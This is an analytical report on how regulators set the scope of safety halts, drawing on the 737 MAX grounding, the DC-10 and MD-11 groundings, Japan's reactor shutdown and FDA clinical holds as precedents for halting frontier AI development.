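# Stopping one product or a whole class: aviation, nuclear and drug precedents for AI halts

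## How regulators set the scope of a halt

When a product is, or might be, dangerous, a regulator can order people to stop using, selling, testing or developing it until they meet certain conditions. Such an order is a halt, and so is an agreement among companies or governments to do the same. The scope of a halt is the set of products it covers. After a crash or a death, the regulator has to decide whether to stop one version of the product, every unit of it, or all similar products, often before investigators have found the cause.

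A halt can cover one product or a whole class. In March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded a single Boeing series, the 737 MAX, while Airbus jets kept flying. When the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant happened in March 2011, Japan had more than 50 operable reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026). All of them went offline, some at once and the rest over the following months as they came due for maintenance. The Fukushima Daiichi reactors were boiling-water designs, but the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026) shows that pressurised-water reactors were also idle, including Tomari-3, which stopped in May 2012 and has not run since.

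### Three scopes on one scale

A configuration-specific halt covers only units of a certain variant of a product, or those with a certain engine, part or software version. A type-specific halt covers every unit of one product or design but does not affect rival products. A class-wide halt covers all products of a kind, whoever makes them. For aircraft and reactors, this is usually called a "fleet-wide" halt.

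A halt on one product and a halt on a whole class are points on a scale, and where a halt falls on it depends on how finely one divides the products. Aviation regulators approve the design of an aircraft model, its type design, and issue a type certificate for it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has one certificate for the whole 737 family, from the 737-100 to the MAX (EASA, 2025). The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), covered only two US models, the 737-8 and the 737-9. Both aircraft that crashed were 737-8s. The FAA included the 737-9 because the two have "nearly identical design features". It could have grounded only the 737-8, or the older 737s as well, and any of these halts would have been type-specific in some sense.

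Geography also limits scope. The 2019 order applied to US airlines wherever they flew, but to foreign airlines only in US territory. Japan's shutdown covered the whole class of reactors within Japan, while most other countries with reactors kept theirs running.

### Aircraft: directives, certificates and emergency orders

The FAA ordinarily uses an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, which can forbid flight until the owner has done so. Directives are governed by Part 39 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, currently online as eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2026). To issue one, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is "likely to exist or develop" in others of the "same type design", so damage found only in one airframe does not qualify. A "product" is an aircraft, an engine, a propeller or an appliance, so a directive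 against an engine model can apply to aircraft from several manufacturers. Each flight made without complying is a separate violation.

An airworthiness directive can apply to much less than a whole type. Its applicability section lists the models it covers and, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (AD)* explains, can also specify installed part numbers or modifications. Regulators can therefore use the same instrument to halt a whole type or only certain configurations. Owners may also propose another way of dealing with the hazard and use it if the FAA agrees that it gives an acceptable level of safety.

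The word "likely" lets the agency act without a known cause. On November 8, 2025, after an engine and its pylon (the structure that joins engine to wing) tore off an MD-11 during takeoff, the FAA grounded all MD-11s. Six days later it extended the order to the older DC-10 and MD-10, treating them as the "same type design" because their pylon structure was similar. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the published version of the wider order, put the number of US aircraft affected at 167 and stated that the cause was still under investigation.

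Suspending the type certificate is a heavier measure. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA's Administrator may suspend "any part of a certificate" after an investigation, if safety and the public interest require it. This allows the FAA to suspend one model while the rest of its family keeps flying. The Administrator must give the holder, normally the manufacturer, the reasons for the suspension and, except in an emergency, a chance to answer them. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent body that investigates US accidents, and an appeal ordinarily puts the suspension on hold. If the Administrator declares an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to challenge that declaration before the Board, which must rule within five days of the request.

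For the MAX, the FAA used neither of these. It relied on its general power to issue immediately effective orders when it finds an emergency in air safety. That test does not mention type design, so the law let the FAA choose almost any scope. It still limited the order to one series because its evidence concerned that series.

### Reactors: licence orders and permission to restart

Nuclear regulators act on individual plants and the companies that run them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can modify, suspend or revoke a licence by serving an order on the licensee. eCFR's *Orders* (2026) requires the Commission to allege violations, or to set out "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that justify the action. The licensee normally has twenty days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. The Commission can make the order effective immediately, but if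 the licensee contests this, the Commission's staff must persuade a presiding officer that it rests on adequate evidence rather than suspicion. Stopping every reactor this way would require grounds that apply to every licence.

Japan's *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957), in Japanese Law Translation's English text, similarly allows the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to order "the relevant licensee" to suspend use of a facility that fails the technical criteria. The long halt after Fukushima rested more on the need for permission to restart. New requirements took effect in July 2013, and each operator had to apply for approval of changes to its reactor, its construction plan and its safety programme, then pass inspections.

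An American licence order begins with the regulator's case against a running plant. When a plant is already shut down and needs approval to restart, the burden of proof falls on the operator, and the halt continues until the operator meets it. By August 2026, on JAIF's count, operators had applied to restart 25 of Japan's 33 operable reactors, the NRA had approved 18, and 15 had returned to commercial operation. The NRA had refused one, Tsuruga-2, in November 2024.

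Three of the approved reactors remained idle, which suggests that a restart depends on more than approval. Japan's energy ministry (METI) explains in *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants* that a plant also needs the understanding of local communities. Local consent is not legally binding, but operators need it in practice. Safety work can also delay a restart. The NRA approved Tokai-2 in September 2018, and its owner was still doing the construction work eight years later.

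### Medicines: clinical holds, withdrawals and warnings

A company or institution that wants to test an experimental drug on people in the United States (the sponsor) files an investigational new drug application (IND), under which it may run several trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop or limit these trials with a clinical hold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), no new patients may start the drug during a hold, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety.

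The FDA can place a hold on a trial if it exposes people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or if the sponsor has supplied too little information to assess the risk. The second ground lets the FDA stop a trial without finding that the drug is dangerous, whereas an airworthiness directive requires a finding that an unsafe condition exists. The FDA can also place a hold on a later-stage trial if its design is plainly deficient.

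The order must identify the trials it covers. Under the policy of the FDA's drug centre, a full hold stops all trials under an application, while a partial hold stops only certain trials or part of a trial's protocol. A partial hold might bar the highest dose but allow lower ones. Even a full hold applies to only one sponsor's application, so if a rival is testing a closely related drug, the FDA has to decide separately whether to place that sponsor on hold too.

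The FDA uses different tools once a drug is approved. It can withdraw approval if new evidence shows the drug to be unsafe for its approved use, generally after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, although manufacturers often take a product off the market themselves. An approval, like a trial application, belongs to a particular company and product. When a whole group of related drugs shares a hazard, the agency more often requires a class warning, which puts the same caution on every label in the group. Sales continue under a class warning, which shows that a regulator can act on a whole class with a mild measure.

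### How the legal unit steers the scope

Each instrument starts from a unit, and widening a halt beyond that unit takes extra work.

| Instrument | Unit it starts from | Step needed to stop a whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directive | A type design, or units of it with a given part | Findings for each other design |
| Suspension of a type certificate | One certificate, or part of it | Action against every certificate holder |
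| US reactor licence order | One licence | Grounds that hold for every licensee |
| Japanese restart approval | One reactor, judged by common standards | New standards that every reactor must meet |
| Clinical hold | Trials under one sponsor's application | A hold on each sponsor |

Japan differs from the other cases in the table because the NRA had rewritten standards that applied to all reactors, so it did not need to prove a fault in any particular one. Aviation and drug regulators start with a single design or sponsor and have to justify extending a halt beyond it, which tends to keep halts narrow. This tendency is limited, though, as the FAA widened the MD-11 order in under a week once its engineers saw a reason to.

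The reason for halting more than one product was a shared cause, meaning a flaw or hazard that several products have in common, so that failure in one is evidence about the others. In grounding the MAX, the FAA cited the "possibility of a shared cause" behind the two crashes. The same reasoning applies to aircraft that have never had an accident. A bad part casts doubt on every product that contains it, a flawed design on every product built to that design, and a weak safety standard on every product approved under it, including products with no engineering in common. The group of products affected does not have to match the unit specified in the statute.

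Scope also affects what people use instead, and the harm or benefit from those replacements is called the substitution effect. A type-specific halt leaves close rivals available, so an airline can put passengers on another jet. A class-wide halt removes those rivals too, so people turn to something less similar, such as another source of electricity, a car, or no treatment. Drug law partly accounts for this. Under the eCFR, the FDA may put a hold on a trial that lacks an adequate, well-controlled design if another drug for the same patients has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. The FDA ordinarily uses this ground to stop new enrolment without cutting off people already on the drug. The two findings behind an airworthiness directive do not cover substitutes. When the FAA grounded the DC-10 and MD-11, it had "no definitive data" even on what the inspections and repairs would cost.

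A halt's release condition is what must be shown before the halt ends, and some conditions are far more exact than others. The 2019 order grounding the 737 MAX was to last until the Administrator found it no longer necessary to meet the emergency, which gave Boeing little guidance on what to build. By the time the FAA lifted the order in 2020, it had settled on an amended design and required corrective work on existing aircraft, new pilot training and maintenance before they returned to service, according to its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022). For a clinical hold, the FDA must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days of imposing it. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to lift the hold or say why not, and the trial stays on hold if the agency doesn't reply. Release can also narrow a halt over time, as in Japan, where reactors stopped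 as a class and have restarted one by one.

### The question for AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time, and its lineage is that model together with the versions and successors its developer builds from it. Suppose a rule sets a capability trigger, a test result or observed ability that sets off a halt, and one frontier model meets it. The halt could be type-specific, stopping only that model's lineage, or class-wide, stopping all comparable training at every developer.

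### Questions for each case

Halts on aircraft, reactors and medicines offer evidence on that choice, provided one asks the same things of each:

- What did the regulator know on the day it acted, and what was still a guess?
- What did the failed product share with the others, whether a part, a design, a site hazard or a set of rules?
- Who had the power to stop it? After the second MAX crash the EU, China and others banned the aircraft within 48 hours, as The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* recounts, while the FAA still saw "no basis" for doing so.
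- What did people use in place of the halted product, and was it safer?
- What lifted the halt: a repair, a new standard, a finding that the product was sound, or politics?
- How does the scope look now, judged both by what the regulator could have known and by what investigators learned later?

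## The Boeing 737 MAX grounding, 2019 to 2020

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a single-aisle jet that the FAA first certified in 1967. It entered passenger service in May 2017. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying for the four and a half months between the crashes and then grounded it for 20 months.

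### What the software did

The MAX has larger and more powerful engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. To address this, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

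MCAS works only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, as the FAA (2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It responds to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle gets too high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The column then feels heavier as the pilot pulls back, which the rules require.

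MCAS's original design had three weaknesses that together were lethal. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so one bad sensor could set it off in ordinary flight. If the pilots countered it with the electric trim switch, releasing the switch reset the system, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command also moved the stabiliser by a fixed increment regardless of its position, so after several commands the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated that aircraft's replacement sensor and that nobody had caught the error.

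The flaw was specific to the MAX series, in which every aircraft had MCAS. The 737 NG has a related system that adjusts the stabiliser as speed changes, but it has no MCAS, so the FAA left it out of the later recertification. Airbus's competing jets did not have Boeing's software either. The FAA could not have told airlines to fly the MAX with MCAS removed, because the aircraft would not meet the handling rules without it or something comparable. The FAA therefore had no safe and legal configuration to exempt, and grounding the whole series was the narrowest halt that would have dealt with the hazard.

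Individual MAX aircraft differed in one way that mattered to pilots. Boeing had intended every MAX to display an alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Regulators could in theory have grounded only the aircraft without a working alert, but MCAS would still have relied on one sensor in all the others.

### A directive after the first crash

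Indonesian investigators shared their first analysis of Lion Air's flight recorder with the FAA on November 4, 2018. The agency made a preliminary risk assessment the next day and issued an emergency airworthiness directive on November 7, but did not ground the aircraft. Under the directive, crews who encountered certain symptoms were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the motor that moves it.

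The FAA had some evidence that this would work. On the aircraft's previous flight, the same sensor had failed in the same way, and the crew had used the cut-out switches and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work out what was happening and correct it. One success is weak support for this, particularly as the next crew to face the failure had died.

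FAA engineers had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive, but the agency removed it. Its Administrator, Stephen Dickson, later told Congress that pilots had never seen the name in their manuals and that introducing it could confuse them in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, disagreed. She told the House Transportation Committee that the directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not distinguish an MCAS failure from other problems, and that the cues of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. The directive also required no training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, under pressure from its customers.

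Pilots did not know about MCAS because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out of the documents, and the FAA had agreed. The president of American Airlines' pilot union testified that Boeing's commercial aim was an aircraft that felt like the older 737 and needed little extra training. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Under the agreement that deferred the prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The two pilots had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the group, but they did not correct what they had said. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines and $500 million for victims' families. A jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors brought to trial.

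The FAA was therefore judging the risk with incomplete information. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot recognises and reacts to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. The Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency about the test. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

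### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On December 3, 2018, FAA staff used the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to forecast crashes if pilots had the new directive but Boeing never repaired MCAS. They predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, which they estimated at 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years. A review board at the FAA's Seattle office considered the analysis on December 11, and the aircraft continued to fly.

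The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019, so the relevant risk was that of a crash in the few months before then, with a much smaller fleet. People often quote the estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years as though the agency had expected a crash every two years and accepted it. Spread evenly, the estimate comes to one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Between the two accidents, the world fleet grew from about 240 to 387 and flew a little over 100 aircraft-years, which gives around a 1 per cent chance of a second crash in that period. The true implied risk was probably higher, because Boeing would have needed many years to build the full fleet and the 15 crashes would have been spread over fewer aircraft-years, but it was still a few per cent at most.

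The forecast depended heavily on a guess that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If that share had been one in ten, with the rest of the model unchanged, the forecast would have been about 150 crashes. The second accident, after so little flying, was strong evidence that the guess was wrong.

A House Transportation Committee staff report called the decision to keep the plane flying a gamble with the public's safety. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Dickson defended the decision by saying that the FAA did not yet know the root cause of the Lion Air crash. This is only partly convincing, because Dickson also told the Committee in writing that the agency had already decided MCAS needed a design change by the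 time it issued the directive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, explained its reasoning better. Bahrami said that aircraft design treats pilots as part of the system, and that the FAA also relies on them to act in many other scenarios.

That reliance was the weak point, and reviewers have since criticized it. According to HSToday's summary, the inspector general reported in 2023 that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, and recommended updating the TARAM handbook and its numerical guidelines. A National Academy of Sciences panel also found gaps in the method, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. In 2026, accident investigators made the same complaint about the FAA's assessment of a MAX engine problem, which they thought had "relied too heavily on human judgement", according to AviationPros'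 *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

### Three days in March 2019

After the Ethiopian crash, foreign regulators suspended the MAX without waiting for the FAA. By convention they defer to the authority in the country that designed an aircraft, since it holds the engineering data. China acted first, on March 11, the same day the FAA told its counterparts abroad that it had no data from which to "draw any conclusions or take any actions". By March 12 Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany had also suspended the MAX. Several of the authorities mentioned Lion Air in explaining their decisions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

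The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stopped all European operations of the 737-8 and 737-9 that evening. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019) covered every serial number of both models, and its companion *Safety Directive* (2019) barred foreign airlines from flying them commercially to or from Europe. The agency acted without claiming to know the cause, reasoning that at such an early stage "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events".

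About three hours after the European ban took effect, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced that a review of the MAX's record "shows no systemic performance issues". He added that no other authority had supplied data that would justify action. Canada banned the MAX the next day because its government thought satellite tracking data showed possible but unproven similarities between the two flights, as WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports.

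The FAA reversed itself within hours. It had received Aireon's satellite tracking of the Ethiopian flight on March 11, but the raw data needed refining. Boeing and Aireon did this work, which the FAA said it could not do itself, according to Skift (2019). On the morning of March 13, Boeing staff called Bahrami, overlaid the two flight paths on a screen and pointed out how similar they were. They also had a flap actuator from the wreckage, and its position showed that the flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to act. Bahrami told the Committee that he then left his office, went to see Elwell and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The order took effect that afternoon.

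Boeing itself recommended suspending the whole global fleet "out of an abundance of caution", though it still expressed confidence in the aircraft, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. At the time, 59 airlines had the MAX, and US carriers flew 74 of the 387 aircraft.

### Acting before or after the data

FAA staff had disagreed too. Some engineers in Seattle wanted to ground the aircraft while the investigation continued, because the two accidents looked similar to them. One estimated in a draft that the risk was more than 13 times the agency's limit. An FAA official said the estimate "suggested that there was a 25% chance of an accident in 60 days", NBC San Diego reports. The engineer never completed the document, and managers did not review it, because detailed flight data were missing.

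Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, treats the FAA's delay in grounding the plane as senior officials overruling their experts. The inspector general's findings also support the milder reading preferred in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, that officials were waiting to get better data and interpret it. There was also evidence at the time that the crashes did not involve the same system. The inspector general concluded that the delay was consistent with the FAA's usual process, and that the process was out of date.

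The FAA had reasons to hesitate before grounding the MAX. In testimony to Congress in May 2019, it described itself as a data-driven body that manages risk (FAA, 2019), and such a body needs some way to resist public pressure after every accident. Two crashes of one model can be a coincidence. As the authority for the country of design, the FAA also knew that a US grounding would carry more weight than any other country's, and that lifting one would require explaining what had changed.

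Yet the FAA acted before it had proof. Its order relied on "some similarities" that deserved further investigation, a position close to EASA's a day earlier. The agencies differed more in their starting point, since EASA asked whether it could rule out a shared cause and the FAA asked whether anyone had shown one. By March 2019 the FAA already knew that MCAS had a dangerous flaw, that the repair was unfinished and that pilots were the only protection in the meantime. A second crash shortly after takeoff cast doubt on that protection whether or not the flight tracks matched.

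The three days of hesitation probably added little danger. Even on the engineer's draft estimate, the chance of an accident in that time was between 1 and 2 per cent. Letting the fleet fly from November to March mattered far more. During those months Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, but it still had not provided the repair that one of its officials had told American Airlines pilots would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

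### What it took to lift the halt

In the months after the grounding, the FAA worked out the conditions for lifting it and expanded them. Boeing at first concentrated on when MCAS activates and resets. The FAA then widened the review to the whole system that moves the stabiliser, and eventually identified seven safety issues for Boeing to resolve.

The new software directly addresses what happened on the two flights. It compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not use their readings for MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can no longer restart it by touching the trim switch. The software also stops MCAS from moving the stabiliser so far that the crew cannot control the nose with the column.

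The wider review led to other requirements. FAA and Boeing engineers found a very unlikely computer fault that could also drive the stabiliser the wrong way unless the pilots reacted in time. Boeing added a monitor that lets the two flight control computers check each other and shut down a false command. It also had to separate wires in the stabiliser's electric trim system after finding that their spacing broke the rules. The FAA required a working sensor-disagreement alert on every aircraft, and Boeing wrote or revised eight emergency procedures.

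Before a stored aircraft could carry passengers, its airline had to install the changes, test the sensors and make what the FAA (2020) called an "operational readiness flight". The airline also had to accept tighter limits on flying when certain equipment wasn't working. Pilots needed new training, including simulator sessions. As late as January 2019, Boeing had proposed that reading about MCAS would be enough.

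The FAA normally delegates part of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees. For the MAX redesign, it made every finding of compliance itself and spent more than 60,000 staff hours on the review. It also decided to inspect each newly built MAX before issuing its airworthiness certificate, according to an FAA timeline (2020). However, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The finding was awkward because much had depended on pilots' reaction time in 2018.

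Grounding the aircraft also gave engineers time to find more faults. In January 2020 the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with new software that had worked in simulators. In April Boeing said it had two more software problems to correct. The FAA separately proposed fines over weakened wing parts on 178 MAX aircraft and 133 aircraft of the previous generation, the 737 NG. The two generations shared the defective part, and the FAA had been able to deal with it by ordering inspections, without grounding the NG.

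The FAA lifted the grounding order on November 18, 2020. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, calls the grounding the longest of a jetliner in US history. American planned to resume MAX flights by late December, and United and Southwest in early 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020).

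Other regulators decided for themselves when to clear the aircraft. EASA did so on January 27, 2021, after its own review. It let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision approaches. China's regulator approved the design changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, almost four years after the halt began. China and the United States had trade and diplomatic disputes during those years, so it is hard to know how much of the delay was due to safety concerns.

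### What the grounding cost

The grounding had little effect on most US travellers at first. American had 24 of the aircraft and used them for 85 of its 6,700 daily departures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019). Airlines could replace some of the grounded planes with older 737s and Airbus jets, which had good safety records, so the switch added little danger for passengers who still flew.

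The losses grew because airlines had planned around deliveries that never came. American estimated that the grounding cut its 2019 pre-tax income by $540 million, and Southwest estimated that it lost $828 million in operating income that year. Both delayed retiring aircraft and cancelled flights they had planned to add. Boeing later compensated its customers for some of these losses. Effects on fares are harder to isolate, since the MAX provided only a small share of US seats and the pandemic disrupted the market within a year.

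Boeing bore the largest direct cost, which it put at $18.6 billion in January 2020. That included $8.3 billion in compensation for customers, and most of the rest came from slower and less efficient production. A later report carried by 2LT, an Australian radio station, puts the cost at more than $20 billion. Boeing kept building the aircraft at a reduced rate after the grounding, then stopped production from January to May 2020. By November it had about 450 finished jets it had been unable to deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020).

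### Why Airbus gained so little at first

Airbus stood to gain the most from the grounding, because its A320 family is the MAX's only close rival in size and range. The two manufacturers' published delivery counts show how far Airbus could take advantage. The Boeing figures include some older 737s and military versions.

| Year | Boeing 737 deliveries | Airbus A320 family deliveries | Airbus share of the two |
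|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 580 | 626 | 52% |
| 2019 | 127 | 642 | 83% |
| 2020 | 43 | 446 | 91% |
| 2021 | 263 | 483 | 65% |
| 2022 | 387 | 516 | 57% |
| 2023 | 396 | 571 | 59% |
| 2024 | 265 | 602 | 69% |
| 2025 | 447 | 607 | 58% |

In 2019 Boeing delivered 453 fewer 737s than in 2018, while Airbus delivered 16 more A320s. Airbus's share of the two models' combined deliveries rose from about half to more than four-fifths, almost entirely because Boeing's deliveries fell.

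Airbus could not fill the gap because its production was already sold years ahead. At the end of 2019 it had around 6,000 unfilled orders for the A320 family, more than nine years of production at its 2019 rate. Expanding a production line takes years because hundreds of suppliers, including the engine makers, must expand too. An airline that cancelled its MAX order would have joined the back of Airbus's queue and waited longer than the MAX repair took.

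Changing manufacturer is also expensive. An airline that flies only 737s has trained its pilots and mechanics on them and bought the spare parts. Boeing had designed the MAX to preserve that advantage, which is why it wanted the aircraft to feel like the NG. With more than 4,700 MAXs on order in March 2019, a number that Fortune (2019) takes from Axios, most customers had strong reasons to wait. In June 2019, three months into the grounding, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 more.

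New orders shifted faster than deliveries. Boeing won more net orders than Airbus in 2018, by 893 to 747. In 2019, cancellations and changes pushed Boeing's total below zero, while Airbus won 768. Over the following year, customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders. The pandemic had left them with too many aircraft, and the grounding often made it easier to cancel, because many contracts let a customer leave without penalty once a delivery was more than a year late. The cancellations therefore should not all be counted as judgements on the MAX's safety.

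Airbus's deliveries help separate the effects of the grounding from those of the pandemic, because Airbus faced only the pandemic. Its A320 deliveries fell by 31 per cent in 2020. If Boeing's 737 deliveries had stayed at their 2018 level in 2019 and then fallen by the same percentage, Boeing would have delivered roughly 980 of the jets over the two years, but it delivered 170. The difference of about 800 is a rough estimate of the deliveries delayed or lost because of the grounding, and it is probably low, since Boeing had planned to raise production. Many of these deliveries were only delayed, and the stored jets raised Boeing's totals in 2021 and 2022 when they reached customers.

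By 2022 Airbus's share had fallen back to 57 per cent, five points above its level before the crashes. It jumped again in 2024 for reasons unrelated to MCAS. The FAA limited Boeing's production after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 that January, and a strike closed the 737 line for almost two months in the autumn.

Boeing entered 2026 stronger than this history would suggest. In 2025 it delivered its most 737s since 2018 and won more net orders than Airbus for the first time since that year. Airbus still delivered 160 more A320-family jets than Boeing delivered 737s in 2025, and that October the A320 family passed the 737 as the most-delivered jetliner in history.

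## The DC-10 in 1979 and the MD-11 in 2025

The flaw in the 737 MAX was in software that only the MAX had. Structural faults are harder to confine, because manufacturers carry structures over from one model to the next. In 1979 a DC-10, a three-engine jet, lost its left engine during take-off, along with the pylon that joined the engine to the wing. In 2025 the same thing happened to an MD-11, which McDonnell Douglas had developed from the DC-10. The FAA began with inspections in 1979 and took 12 days to ground all DC-10s indefinitely. In 2025 it took four days to do the same with the MD-11.

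### The Chicago crash

On May 25, 1979, American Airlines Flight 191 lost its left engine and pylon as it left the runway at Chicago's O'Hare airport. The pylon cut hydraulic lines as it tore away, so the left wing's outer slats, front-edge panels that add lift at low speed, lost hydraulic pressure and retracted. The crew slowed to the speed called for in the engine-failure procedure they had trained on. They didn't know that the damaged wing would stall at that speed, and the stall warning had lost power. The aircraft rolled over and crashed 31 seconds after lift-off, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

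Investigators traced the break to maintenance. McDonnell Douglas had asked airlines to service the bearings in the pylon mounts, and its manual told mechanics to remove the engine first and then the pylon. To save time, American removed them together with a forklift. The clearances were so tight that misaligning the unit by a fraction of an inch during refitting could crack the mount at the rear of the pylon.

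Continental Airlines had devised a similar method. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, Continental's mechanics cracked the same part in December 1978 and again in February 1979, and heard it break both times. The airline attributed both cracks to maintenance error and told neither McDonnell Douglas nor the FAA.

### From one bolt to the whole type

The FAA changed the scope of its response several times as inspectors sent in results.

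| Date in 1979 | Aircraft the FAA stopped | What it had just learned |
|---|---|---|
| May 28 | All US DC-10s, until a visual inspection of the pylon | Investigators had found a broken pylon bolt |
| May 29 | All US DC-10s, until a fuller inspection, to be repeated at least every ten days | The first inspections had found cracks and other defects |
| June 4 | DC-10s whose pylons mechanics had refitted since the last inspection | The cracks seemed to come from the forklift method |
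| June 6 | All US DC-10s indefinitely, and foreign ones in US airspace | Aircraft that had passed inspection also had cracks |

Eight US airlines flew a total of 138 DC-10s, and the early inspections kept them on the ground only briefly, according to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations*, an FAA history (Kraus, 2023). A passengers' association asked the courts to ground the fleet. One federal judge refused to do so before investigators knew the cause, saying that the effect on travellers would be "absolutely tremendous". Another judge ordered a grounding on June 5 but withdrew the order that evening.

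Later that night, FAA officials learned of cracks that the forklift method did not seem to explain. The agency's spokesman said the cracks were appearing "for reasons we don't understand". Before dawn, the Administrator, Langhorne Bond, suspended the DC-10's type certificate because the aircraft "may not be of proper design". Kraus calls this the first grounding of an American-made jetliner.

The new evidence was weaker than it looked that night. The cracks were in two American Airlines aircraft. The FAA reviewed maintenance reports and decided that the airline's handling had caused them after all, according to Robb's (1981) appeals court opinion in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond*. A crack in a different part of a United Airlines pylon apparently had another cause. Even so, the FAA had a good reason to widen the halt. Halting only the damaged aircraft works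 if inspectors can identify them, and the first round of inspections had missed the two American Airlines aircraft.

McDonnell Douglas called the suspension "extreme and unwarranted". According to Time's *Nation*, it argued that the defects had appeared only on the earlier, shorter-range version of the DC-10, so in its view the FAA should have left the other versions alone. The pilots' union, by contrast, wanted a re-examination of the entire aircraft, not just the pylon.

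The FAA set up three teams to review the aircraft's design, manufacture and maintenance. They examined more than 1,500 field reports and 2,365 reports of service difficulties. Bond restored the certificate on July 13, after 37 days. McDonnell Douglas had appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but the Board's members stopped the hearing soon after it began, and once the suspension ended, there was nothing left to decide.

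In hindsight, the forklift damage alone would have justified a narrower halt, covering only the aircraft that American and Continental had serviced with forklifts. But the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc., DC-10, N110AA* also lists design weaknesses as contributing causes, including pylon attachments that were vulnerable to maintenance damage and slats that could retract on one wing only. Other airlines' DC-10s had the same weaknesses. After the accident, the FAA directed airlines to inspect the slat drive before further flight and to improve the stall warning, which the forklift finding alone would not have prompted.

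### Why Europe's DC-10s flew sooner

European governments suspended their DC-10s after the FAA acted, but allowed them to fly again on June 19, more than three weeks before the United States did. Although they had agreed with the FAA on the scope of the halt, they disagreed about what should end it.

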